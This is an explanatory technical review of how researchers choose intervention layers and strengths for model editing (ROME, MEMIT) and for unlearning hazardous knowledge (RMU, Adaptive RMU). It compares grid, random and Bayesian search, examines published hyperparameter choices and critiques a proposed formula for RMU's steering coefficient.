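# Choosing layers and strengths in model editing and unlearning: grid search and its alternatives

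## What has to be chosen when a model is edited or made to forget

A large language model stores what it learned during training in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict the next word in a text. Training is expensive, so developers look for ways to change a small part of what a model has learned without training it again. Model editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a specific query and otherwise behaves as before. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as knowledge useful for building biological weapons, and keeps the rest.

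Model editing and unlearning methods both require choosing an intervention site and an intervention strength. The site is the layer, layers or individual weights that the method may change or act on. The strength is any number that controls how strongly the method acts. Most researchers choose both by trying many combinations and keeping the best one, but some have proposed rules that predict a good choice beforehand. With either approach, a choice that worked on one model, task or objective may not work on another.

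### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. This vector is the token's hidden representation, $h^{(l)}$ after layer $l$. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

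$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

The attention part, $a^{(l)}$, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, $m^{(l)}$, comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small neural network that handles each token separately. The block multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final token's representation.

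The norm of a representation is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norms are usually larger in later layers, so a change of fixed length can be proportionally larger in an early layer than in a late one.

### What an edit needs from the user

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second matrix in one MLP block. The method treats this matrix as a lookup table that takes a key vector representing a subject and returns a value vector containing properties of that subject.

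Suppose the model should place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME feeds the model short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the vectors that reach the second matrix at the last token of the name. That average is the key, $k_*$. Gradient descent then finds a value, $v_*$: the vector which, as the block's output at that token, makes the model predict "Paris" while its general description of the Space Needle stays close to the original. Finally ROME computes a new matrix:

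$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \quad \text{with } \Lambda \text{ such that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The added term is rank-one, meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains this plainly. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. The formula gives the matrix that disturbs the old associations least, in squared error, among all those that return $v_*$ for $k_*$.

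Once the key and value are set, the formula has no strength setting, but the user still has to choose the layer. Meng and colleagues chose one in the middle of the network using causal tracing, which corrupts the input, restores one hidden state at a time and measures how much of the original answer returns. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, in which case the choice among them would hardly matter.

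*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits thousands of facts at once. MEMIT takes a list of facts and alters the MLP matrices in several neighbouring layers. For each fact, it finds the hidden representation that the last of these layers should produce. It then works upward from the lowest layer, and each layer closes an equal share of the gap between the current representation and the target. With six layers, the lowest closes a sixth of the gap, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on.

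For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues used layers 3 to 8. MEMIT also needs a number $\lambda$ that weighs old associations against new ones, typically 15,000. These values do not automatically suit other models. For a LLaMA model, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used layers 5 to 10, cut $\lambda$ to 4,000 and raised the cap on how far a hidden state may move, measured as a fraction of its original norm, from 0.75 to 0.9.

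The same MEMIT paper lists what a good edit has to achieve. If the edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the model should prefer "baseball" to "basketball" (efficacy) and answer the same way when the question is rephrased (generalization). It should still know which sport Kobe Bryant played (specificity), and it should not repeat "baseball baseball baseball" (fluency). A stronger edit can improve efficacy but hurt specificity or fluency.

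### What unlearning needs from the user

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU needs a forget set, the examples whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, the examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Li and colleagues took biology papers and documents from GitHub for the former and Wikipedia text for the latter. RMU then fine-tunes the model, meaning that it continues training, to minimize this loss:

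$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}} \left\| h^{(l)}_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}} \left\| h^{(l)}_{\text{new}}(x) - h^{(l)}_{\text{old}}(x) \right\|^2$$

The forget term is the squared distance between the model's representations of hazardous text at layer $l$ and one fixed random vector, $c\,u$. The retain term is the squared distance between the representations of harmless text and their values in the original model. Both terms average over tokens. In Li and colleagues' experiments, increasing the norm of the representations of hazardous text in the earlier layers seemed to make it hard for later layers to process that text.

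| Symbol | Role | What the user settles |
|---|---|---|
| $l$ | Layer at which the loss measures distances | One layer, and which weights may change |
| $c$ | Steering coefficient: the length of the target vector | A positive number with no obvious scale |
| $u$ | Random direction of length one, fixed for the whole run | Nothing except the random draw |
| $\alpha$ | Retain weight | A positive number with no obvious scale |
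| $D_{\text{forget}}$, $D_{\text{retain}}$ | Texts to forget and texts to protect | Which texts to collect |

Li and colleagues found that updating the weights of layers $l-2$, $l-1$ and $l$ was enough. The number of training steps must also be chosen, though it does not appear in the formula.

With well-chosen settings, RMU greatly lowers a model's accuracy on the targeted questions and has little effect on its general performance. The accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, it fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. RMU is still used as a baseline, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), which builds on it.

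### Why ordinary training does not settle these choices

Gradient descent computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A layer index can't be adjusted this way because there is no layer between 7 and 8.

The strengths $\alpha$ and $c$ are continuous, but choosing them by minimizing the RMU loss would give useless values. The retain term is never negative, so the loss is lowest at $\alpha = 0, where nothing protects the knowledge the model should keep. The $c$ that minimizes the loss puts the target as close as possible to the existing representations, so training pushes them as little as possible. The strengths therefore have to be chosen using a score other than the loss. In principle, one could differentiate that score through the entire training run, but the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes tuning by gradient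 descent as very hard.

Site and strength also interact. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, held the strength $c$ at 6.5 on Zephyr-7B and moved the unlearning layer from 3 to 31. RMU was effective at layers 3 to 10 and ineffective from 11 onward. In the early layers, the norms of the forget-set representations started below 6.5 and grew toward it. In the later layers, the norms already exceeded 6.5 and stayed where they were, and the forget loss did not converge. Someone who fixes the strength before looking for the best layer may therefore reject layers that would work with a larger $c$. However, raising $c$ at layer 7 significantly lowered MMLU accuracy as well as reducing WMDP accuracy further.

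A forgetting objective also doesn't specify how much harm to the rest of the model is too much. Gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method that raises the training loss on the forget set, is the clearest example, because that loss has no upper limit. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) kept gradient ascent under control with conservative learning rates, monitoring and early stopping.

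RMU's retain term protects only what the retain set covers. With an early version of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT, Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell from 58.5 to 57.0, while its virology score fell from 52.4 to 22.9, which is below chance. The Wikipedia text in the retain set did not distinguish the virology worth keeping from the virology to remove. Whether the drop in virology is acceptable depends on who will use the model and cannot be determined from the value of the loss.

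### Searching for a setting

Such choices are called hyperparameters in machine learning. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) defines them as configuration variables that control how an algorithm behaves. The usual way to set them is to choose values, run the whole procedure as a black box, and look at the score. The score should come from held-out validation data, examples not used in training. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) present tuning this way. For unlearning, the validation data must cover both the knowledge to remove and the abilities to keep. The final results should come from a third set of examples, because the best of many scores on one set is partly luck.

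Grid search lists a few values for each setting, runs the method at every combination and keeps the one that scores best. The number of runs is the product of the list lengths. Searching layers 3 to 31 with five values each of $c$ and $\alpha$ takes 725 runs, each with a round of fine-tuning and an evaluation. *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps* (2019) still describes grid search as easy to replicate, and as reliable when there are few settings.

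Random search draws the combinations at random instead. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that it is more efficient than a grid. This is partly because 25 runs on a five-by-five grid test only five values of each setting, while 25 random draws can test 25, which helps when one setting matters far more than the other.

Bayesian search fits a probabilistic model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next combination to try. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020) reviews studies in which Bayesian search consistently beats random search, but only slightly, and does worse than random search given twice as many runs.

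All three need a way to compare settings when forgetting conflicts with utility, which is how well the model still performs on everything it was meant to keep. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one; *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) defines this formally. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier.

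The same comparison works between methods, as in the figures Huu-Tien and colleagues report for Zephyr-7B. After unlearning with SCRUB, an older method, the model scored 43.8 percent on WMDP biology and 51.2 on MMLU. With RMU at layer 7, it scored 28.8 and 56.8, so RMU dominates SCRUB on these two measures. With Adaptive RMU, a variant that scales $c$ to the norm of each representation, it scored 23.7 and 55.0. The model forgets more with Adaptive RMU than with RMU but scores lower on MMLU, so neither method dominates the other.

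A selection criterion is the score used to choose among settings already tried. Adaptive RMU wins if the criterion is the points lost on WMDP biology minus the points lost on MMLU, but RMU wins if the criterion allows a loss of at most two points on MMLU. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) addresses criteria of the second kind, which keep one risk below a limit while minimizing another. Criteria can also be indirect. Hager and colleagues assumed that they had no difficult validation questions, so they trained a small classifier to predict from the model's hidden representations whether its answers were right, and kept the setting at which those predictions varied most.

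A selection rule predicts a good setting without running the full intervention at every candidate, but checking its predictions still requires a criterion. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, use both. Their criterion is rewrite accuracy, which measures how reliably the edited model gives the new answer. To find the best layer, they edit at every layer and keep the one with the highest rewrite accuracy. They also propose a rule that ranks the layers from gradients on a sample of queries, without performing any edits.

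### What "principled" can mean

Researchers often call a rule principled, in contrast to trial and error, but they can mean several things by it. The rule may derive a setting from a model of the mechanism. For example, an editing method may change the middle MLP layers because causal tracing suggests that those layers recall facts. The rule may instead use a measurable quantity, such as a gradient or a norm, with no strong theory of why that quantity should matter. Or it may enforce the desired result directly through a constraint, as ROME does with $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, which leaves no strength to tune at that step. A principled method can still involve search. Huu-Tien and colleagues chose the multiplier in Adaptive RMU by grid search.

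Only tests can show whether a rule is reliable. Datta and colleagues cite earlier work in which causal tracing scores were often poorly correlated with editing success, even though the scores rest on a careful causal analysis. Constraints can also give poor results. ROME satisfies its equation exactly each time it inserts a fact, but when Meng and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J one after another, accuracy on the edited facts ended at 21.0 percent, below the untouched model's 26.4 percent. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0 to 0.9 percent. MEMIT, which does not force an exact match, reached 96.7 percent on the edited facts and 26.6 percent on the unrelated ones.

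## What published papers report about their own searches

Papers on unlearning and editing usually describe their hyperparameter searches in an appendix, which lists the values the researchers tried and those they kept. These appendices are the best available record of how people choose layers and strengths in practice. In unlearning, researchers tend to take the layers from earlier work and search over strengths. In their editing paper, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) instead kept the strengths from earlier work and searched over layers.

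### Inherited layers and the cost of a grid

When $l = 7$, RMU updates layers 5, 6 and 7, and later papers have often reused this set. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained these layers in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) did the same in *CRISP* with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 26. Their own method, also called CRISP, finds features of the hidden representations that hazardous text activates and trains the model to suppress them. Here too they updated only early layers, 3 to 9, citing earlier work as the reason.

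The habit of using layer 7 has some support. Huu-Tien and colleagues found RMU effective on Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10, and layer 7 is well inside that range. But that result covers only one model at one strength, and a layer that works may not be the best one.

Cost is probably a large part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether textbook passages written by a language model could replace a forget set collected by experts. For each model and forget set, they searched over these RMU settings:

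| Setting | Values | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Layers trained | 5, 6 and 7 together | 1 |
| Retain weight α | 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 3 |
| Steering coefficient c | 5; 50; 500 | 3 |
| Training steps | 50; 100 | 2 |
| Random seed for sampling the forget set | Four seeds | 4 |

The layers, α, c and step counts give 18 configurations, or 72 runs with four seeds. The paper compares 12 forget sets on two models, so RMU alone took 1,728 runs if every search covered the full grid. Trying five layers instead of one would have raised that to 8,640. Training is short, since 100 steps of four passages use only 400 passages. Testing each resulting model on the WMDP questions, math word problems, trivia questions and a shortened version of MMLU probably takes longer.

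The other unlearning methods in the comparison had smaller grids, with 9 configurations for Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) and 6 for Representation Rerouting. Luck inflates the best of 18 scores more than the best of 6, which gives RMU a slight advantage. Zhu and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging the three best configurations instead of reporting only the best one. However, they chose configurations and reported results on largely the same questions, except that the final scores used the full MMLU instead of a shortened version. Ashuach and colleagues were stricter. They chose settings on one half of the WMDP questions and reported results on the other.

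A fixed grid can also affect conclusions about the data. Zhu and colleagues built one of their simpler forget sets by asking a model to list key facts about biosecurity. With this set, the best three RMU configurations lowered Mistral's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 67.5 to 45.7 percent, but Llama-3-8B's accuracy barely changed, from 71.0 to 71.2 percent. The forget set may be useless for Llama, or the settings that would make it work may lie outside the grid. The same grid lowered Llama's accuracy to 27.8 percent with the expert forget set, so it does contain settings that work for Llama with other data.

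### The settings that won

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of applying several changes to the same model, such as an edit followed by compression, in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. They first needed a working version of RMU, and their search for its settings is one of the few here that varied the layer. For Llama-3-8B, they listed layers 3 and 17, five values of α from 1 to 10,000, and five training durations from 100 to 300 batches, which makes 50 combinations. They chose layer 3, α = 1,000 and 250 batches.

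Most combinations either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its general performance. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found no effective RMU settings for Yi 1.5 9B Chat, a model of similar size, so they left RMU out of their experiments on that model. A search of ordinary size may therefore find no usable settings for a new model.

The failures on Llama may be partly due to how the grid was built. Kolbeinsson and colleagues left c at the default in Li and colleagues' code, but a late layer generally needs a larger c than an early one. Half of the combinations used layer 17, and many of those may have done nothing because c was too small for that layer.

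Ashuach and colleagues tuned RMU separately for biology and cybersecurity on each of their two models. They published the winning settings, shown here with the accuracy on held-out questions before and after unlearning:

| Model and task | α | c | Learning rate | WMDP accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 5 | 30 | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 68.3 → 34.5 | 61.2 → 59.5 |
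| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 1,000 | 100 | 1.69 × 10⁻⁵ | 41.0 → 33.7 | 61.2 → 61.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | 30 | 1,000 | 4.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.3 → 27.8 | 46.3 → 42.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 50 | 100 | 5.43 × 10⁻⁵ | 33.9 → 28.7 | 46.3 → 44.8 |

On Llama, the α selected for cybersecurity is 200 times the one selected for biology. The selected steering coefficient c was smaller for biology than for cybersecurity on Llama but larger on Gemma, so a rule that one topic always needs a larger c would fail on one of the two models.

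Two of these winning settings are at the upper limit of the search, which was 1,000 for both α and c, so a larger value might have done better. Similarly, Kolbeinsson and colleagues selected layer 3, the earliest they tried, so an even earlier layer might have done better.

The selected values differed even more in searches on another task. Researchers adapted RMU to make Llama-3-8B and GPT-J forget single tokens within memorized email addresses and synthetic Social Security numbers, again training layers 5 to 7. On GPT-J, the search yielded c = 1,000 for the Social Security numbers and c = 0.161 for the email addresses, a ratio of about 6,200. On Llama-3-8B, it yielded 1 for both α and c for the Social Security numbers, and 1,000 for both for the email addresses.

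None of these settings worked well, though. RMU scored between 12 and 18 on a 0-to-100 scale that combines forgetting with preservation, while the best method scored between 62 and 90. If every candidate setting does poorly, the best one is only weak evidence of where good settings are.

### Searching over layers for an edit

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. Park and Jo compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, which are ordinary models of the same sizes.

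One study of four models took MEMIT's learning rate, its cap on how far a hidden state may move and its other strengths from an existing software package. It searched only over layers, because earlier defaults did not transfer reliably across the models. It tested every window of four consecutive layers by inserting 500 facts and measuring efficacy and generalization. LLaMA-3 and LLaDA have 32 layers each, and Qwen2.5 and Dream have 28, which gives 108 windows in total. The search selected layers 1 to 4 for LLaMA-3, 4 to 7 for LLaDA, 7 to 10 for Qwen2.5 and 4 to 7 for Dream. Although Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights, their selected windows share only layer 7.

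Park and Jo chose a window by ranking all windows on efficacy and on generalization, then adding the two ranks. They left out specificity because the windows that best preserved neighbouring facts tended to edit too weakly. Adding ranks ignores the size of the differences. A window that leads the next by a tenth of a point gains as much as one that leads by ten points, so a near tie on one metric can determine which window is chosen.

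The sweep was also limited by its test facts, since 481 of the 500 new answers were a single token long on LLaDA. On four-token answers from another dataset, LLaDA's efficacy was only 26.5 percent. Quadrupling the optimization steps raised it to 39 percent. Park and Jo then changed the edit's objective to also cover answers with some of the blanks already filled in, and efficacy reached 73 percent with the same number of steps. A search over layers or step counts would not have found this larger gain, because it came from changing the objective.

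### What Bayesian search changes

Ashuach and colleagues used Bayesian search instead of a grid. For RMU, they allowed ten values each for α and c, from 2 to 1,000, and any learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Their search took 200 runs, while a grid over the same values of α and c with only five learning rates would take 500. Bayesian search can also find a learning rate such as 5.43 × 10⁻⁵, which a hand-picked grid would be unlikely to include.

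A Bayesian search still requires people to make most of the setup decisions. Ashuach and colleagues set the limits on α and c, fixed RMU's layers at 5 to 7 and chose the score to maximize. Like a grid search, their Bayesian search only tried values within those limits, so it could not test whether Gemma would have done better on biology with c above 1,000.

The best setting for one task does not predict the best setting for the next. Ashuach and colleagues ran 200 configurations for each of three methods on each of four pairings of model and domain, 2,400 in total. They could not have worked out the best RMU setting for the fourth pairing from the best settings for the first three. Starting each search from the previous best setting might have saved some runs, but they would still have had to run unlearning and score the result to learn whether the old setting suited the new task.

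Few papers directly test whether tuned settings can be reused. The researchers who tuned RMU on email addresses also applied those settings, unchanged, to memorized web addresses, and did the same for six other methods. All seven methods scored lower on the web addresses. The settings may have transferred badly, or web addresses may be harder to forget. A second search on the web addresses would have separated these explanations.

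### Narrow peaks or broad plateaus

The winning settings could be scattered because each task has its own narrow optimum and needs its own careful search, or because many settings score about equally well and one comes out ahead by chance. In the second case, a much smaller search would do almost as well, and the exact winning values would mean little.

Chance could affect the outcome of these searches. To choose settings, Ashuach and colleagues measured general ability on the first ten questions of each MMLU subject, 570 in all, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. For cybersecurity, they used about 100 computer science questions to measure the knowledge the model should keep, which gives a standard error of about five points. Comparisons between settings are somewhat less noisy because all settings are tested on the same questions, but the search could easily miss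 a real difference of one or two points.

Ashuach and colleagues favour the plateau explanation. They plotted forgetting against retained accuracy for all 200 configurations of each method. They note that in the cybersecurity plots, RMU's results cluster tightly near the ideal point, where the model guesses at random on the hazardous questions and keeps its accuracy on the harmless ones. They take this as a sign that RMU is robust to the choice of hyperparameters.

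This evidence is weaker than it looks because Bayesian search runs more trials near settings that have already scored well, so its results would cluster even if the good region were small. Gemma also had little cybersecurity knowledge to remove. It started at 33.9 percent, and guessing gives 25, so a setting that did nothing would still land within nine points of the target.

The failures that Kolbeinsson and colleagues report suggest that only a narrow range of settings works well, but the share of failures depends on which values a grid includes. Their grid covered four orders of magnitude in α and combined a late layer with an unchanged c. A grid concentrated around the best setting would have produced fewer failures on the same model.

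Comparing papers gives some support to a plateau, or at least a long ridge along which a change in one setting offsets a change in another. Zhu and colleagues never tried α below 100, while Ashuach and colleagues chose 5 for biology on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, yet the outcomes are similar. Zhu and colleagues' best configurations lowered biology accuracy to 27.8 percent and MMLU by 4.1 points, while the setting with α = 5 lowered biology accuracy to 34.5 percent and MMLU by 1.7 points. The forget sets and step counts may account for part of the difference, so this evidence is only suggestive.

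None of these papers includes a table of RMU scores for every combination, which a reader could use to settle the question. Kolbeinsson et al. give the lists of values and the winning combination. Zhu et al. and Ashuach et al. plot the result of each run and mark the best ones, but do not say which α and c produced each point.

Even published settings can be unreliable. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tuned gradient difference, which adds a retain term to gradient ascent. They found that giving this term far more weight could make gradient difference competitive with RMU, although earlier researchers had found the method barely better than gradient ascent. The weight is 400 in their text but 40 in their table. The same table lists four learning rates, but the selected rate is not one of them.

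The selection score in *CRISP* has a similar problem. As printed, its retention part is negative whenever accuracy falls, which makes no sense in the geometric mean that Ashuach and colleagues describe. They must have computed something slightly different. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) list differences in hyperparameter selection among the obstacles to reproducing results. Their software framework for unlearning in models that handle both images and text keeps each experiment's settings in a configuration file, which would make such mismatches easier to catch.

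For editing, Park and Jo do publish scores that separate a peak from a plateau. They tested five windows on each of three further diffusion models, using 100 facts. Each entry gives efficacy and then generalization, in percent, with the selected window in bold:

| Layers edited | LLaDA-1.5 | DiffuLLaMA | DiffuGPT-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 89 / 48 | 93 / 57 | 81 / 41 |
| 2 to 5 | 95 / 57 | **96 / 67** | 81 / 46 |
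| 4 to 7 | **95 / 59** | 94 / 58 | 84 / 51 |
| 6 to 9 | 95 / 56 | 91 / 47 | **91 / 52** |
| 8 to 11 | 94 / 53 | 86 / 42 | 89 / 39 |

On LLaDA-1.5, four of the five windows score within one point of each other on efficacy, which is less than the standard error of about two points for 100 facts. The selected window, layers 4 to 7, leads the next best on generalization by only two points. With another sample of facts, the search could easily have selected layers 2 to 5, and the edits would have worked about as well. The peak is clearer on DiffuLLaMA, where the best window leads the runner-up by nine points on generalization and the worst by 25, so using LLaDA-1.5's layers there would have made the edits noticeably worse.

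Editing also seems to work at different layers in LLaMA-3-8B. Park and Jo edited layers 1 to 4 of the instruction-tuned version with the cap on hidden-state movement at 0.75, and 494 of 500 edits succeeded. Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 of the base version with the cap at 4, and edit success was still about 96 percent after they had also run RMU on the model. The second study used different facts, smaller batches and a different measure of success, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but both settings work even though they share only layer 4.

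Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tested the effect of layer choice more directly. In their main experiments, RMU and MEMIT changed different layers. When they set both methods to change the same layers, the error scores for editing, unlearning and general ability moved by at most two points.

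## Mathematical accounts of how strong an unlearning intervention should be

Computing the right steering coefficient, c, from the model itself would remove most of the need to search for it. Huu-Tien and colleagues tried to do this for RMU. They offer a theory of why RMU makes a model forget, an expression for c, and Adaptive RMU, a method that sets the length of the target vector automatically. The method is only loosely connected to the theory. It is based on a measurement of norms, whereas the expression for c, taken literally, would give values at which the model forgets very little.

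### Why moving a representation should spoil the answer

The theory begins by assuming that unlearning has succeeded. Every token of hazardous text then has the representation $cu + \epsilon$ at layer $l$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error that follows a normal distribution with covariance $\eta I$. Let $g$ be the computation that the later layers perform, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns the final representation into logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Because $\epsilon$ is small, a first-order approximation gives

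$$W g(cu + \epsilon) \approx W g(cu) + W G \epsilon$$

where $G$ is the Jacobian of $g$ at $cu$, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The logits therefore follow a normal distribution with mean $W g(cu)$ and covariance $\eta\, W G G^{\top} W^{\top}$.

Huu-Tien and colleagues interpret this variance as randomness in the logits, which lowers the model's confidence and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They add that a larger $c$ could increase the randomness, since the variance of the entries of $cu$ grows with $c^2$, but that $g$ is too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

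The algebra supports a narrower conclusion, that the output hardly depends on which hazardous question the user asked, because the mean $W g(cu)$ is the same for all of them. That alone would greatly reduce multiple-choice accuracy, since a model that always answers B with complete confidence also scores about 25 percent. The $c^2$ argument concerns variation between draws of $u$, but each run uses a single draw.

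To test the claim about confidence, the researchers asked Zephyr-7B the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, before and after applying RMU at layer 7 with c set to 1, 2, 5 and 10. They generated 30 tokens per question and recorded the largest logit each time. These logits tended to be lower and more tightly clustered after RMU. The lower values are consistent with lower confidence, but the largest logit is an imperfect measure of confidence because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The tighter clustering is more consistent with outputs that ignore the question than with outputs that are more random.

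### An expression for c

The second part of the theory uses noise sensitivity, which measures how much the output of later layers changes when noise $\xi$ is added to a representation. For the average representation of the forget set, $\hat{h}$, it is

$$\Phi = \frac{\| g(\hat{h} + \xi) - g(\hat{h}) \|^2}{\| g(\hat{h}) \|^2}$$

Replacing $\hat{h}$ with $cu + \epsilon$ is the same as adding the noise $\xi = cu + \epsilon - \hat{h}$. Huu-Tien and colleagues define unlearning as minimizing $\Phi$ for this noise. They then replace $g$ with its Jacobian $J$ at the original representation, which turns the problem into

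$$\min_c \frac{\| J(cu + \epsilon - \hat{h}) \|^2}{\| J\hat{h} \|^2}$$

The numerator is quadratic in c and the denominator doesn't contain it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c^* = \frac{(Ju)^{\top} J(\hat{h} - \epsilon)}{\| Ju \|^2} = \frac{\| J(\hat{h} - \epsilon) \|}{\| Ju \|} \cos\big(Ju,\, J(\hat{h} - \epsilon)\big)$$

Among all multiples of $u$, this one has the effect on later layers that most resembles the effect of the original representation.

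The derivation assumes that one average can represent the whole forget set, that the error $\epsilon$ does not depend on $c$, and that a linear approximation holds all the way from $\hat{h}$ to $cu$. The last assumption is doubtful because an effective target is often longer than the original representation, so the change in the representation is not small.

The most questionable assumption is that unlearning minimizes noise sensitivity. When $\Phi$ is small, the later layers produce nearly the same output, and the model can still answer the question. Minimizing $\Phi$ therefore selects the least disruptive target. In the simplest case, where $J$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is zero, $c^* = \|\hat{h}\| \cos(u, \hat{h})$. For a representation of norm 5 whose cosine with $u$ is 0.1, this gives $c^* = 0.5$. This formula can never give a value above the norm, but the experiments with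 RMU suggest that $c$ has to exceed it.

The confusion seems to come from using one symbol for two things. RMU minimizes a distance to $cu$ by changing the updated model's representation, whereas the derivation holds $\hat{h}$ at its original value and varies c. A better model of forgetting would make $\Phi$ large on hazardous text and small on harmless text. It would also need a limit on acceptable harm to give a value for c.

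Huu-Tien and colleagues use the expression mainly to argue that forget-set representations align more closely with $u$ when c is larger. This is consistent with their measurements, in which most cosines after unlearning were close to 1 when c was 5 or 10. A simpler explanation doesn't need the Jacobian. For one representation $h$, the forget loss expands to $\|h\|^2 + c^2 - 2c\|h\|\cos(u, h)$, so a given increase in the cosine lowers the loss more when c is larger.

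Huu-Tien and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation does not directly show which c suits which layer, so they added fixed noise to the average forget-set representation in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and measured $\Phi$ at successive depths. $\Phi$ fell with depth, so later layers would need more noise for the same disruption. In the published version, they conclude that early layers need a smaller c and later layers a larger one. (The preprint mistakenly has "larger c" for both.) The inference is reasonable, but it treats disruption as the goal, which contradicts the earlier objective, and it gives only the direction in which c should change with depth, not a value for c.

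### What happens when the norm exceeds c

In the layer sweep on Zephyr-7B with c = 6.5, RMU failed from layer 11 onward, where the norms started above c and hardly changed. Each run used α = 1,200 and 500 training steps.

The paper reports the failure to converge as an observation, without a proof. The forget loss does not prevent a long vector from shrinking. Its gradient with respect to $h$ is $2(h - cu)$, which is large when $h$ is far from the target, whether it is too long or too short.

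Something else must keep the late representations from changing. It may be the retain term, if hazardous and harmless text share much of what gives those representations their large norm. RMU also trains only three layers, which would have to cancel most of what all the earlier layers had added to the vector. Or 500 steps may be too few. The sweep cannot separate these explanations, because the norm, the depth and the amount of processing left all change together from one layer to the next.

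### Scaling the target to each example

Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed length c with a multiple of each example's own norm in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}} \left\| h^{(l)}_{\text{new}}(x) - \beta\, \| h^{(l)}_{\text{old}}(x) \|\, u \right\|^2$$

The retain term stays the same. For illustration, suppose one example has a made-up norm of 3 at an early layer and another has a made-up norm of 20 at a late layer.

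| | Norm 3 | Norm 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Target length with RMU, c = 6.5 | 6.5 (2.2 times the norm) | 6.5 (0.33 times the norm) |
| Target length with Adaptive RMU, β = 2 | 6 | 40 |
| Target length with Adaptive RMU, β = 5 | 15 | 100 |

RMU pushes the first representation to roughly double in norm and the second to shrink to a third, while Adaptive RMU pushes both to grow by the same factor. The original norms don't change during training, so the program can compute them once and store them. Adaptive RMU therefore takes about as much compute as RMU.

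The user still has to choose β. Huu-Tien and colleagues tried values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5. Their analysis suggests only that the target should be longer than the original representation, and any β above 1 meets that condition. They acknowledge that tuning β by grid search leaves the problem of choosing the coefficient "not fully resolved".

They also argue that the new method reduces the search by a factor equal to the number of layers, because RMU needs a search over c at every layer. That saving depends on one value of β working at all layers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, casts doubt on this by stating that deeper layers need larger values of both β and c for effective unlearning.

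At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU improved forgetting slightly and lowered general performance slightly:

| | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

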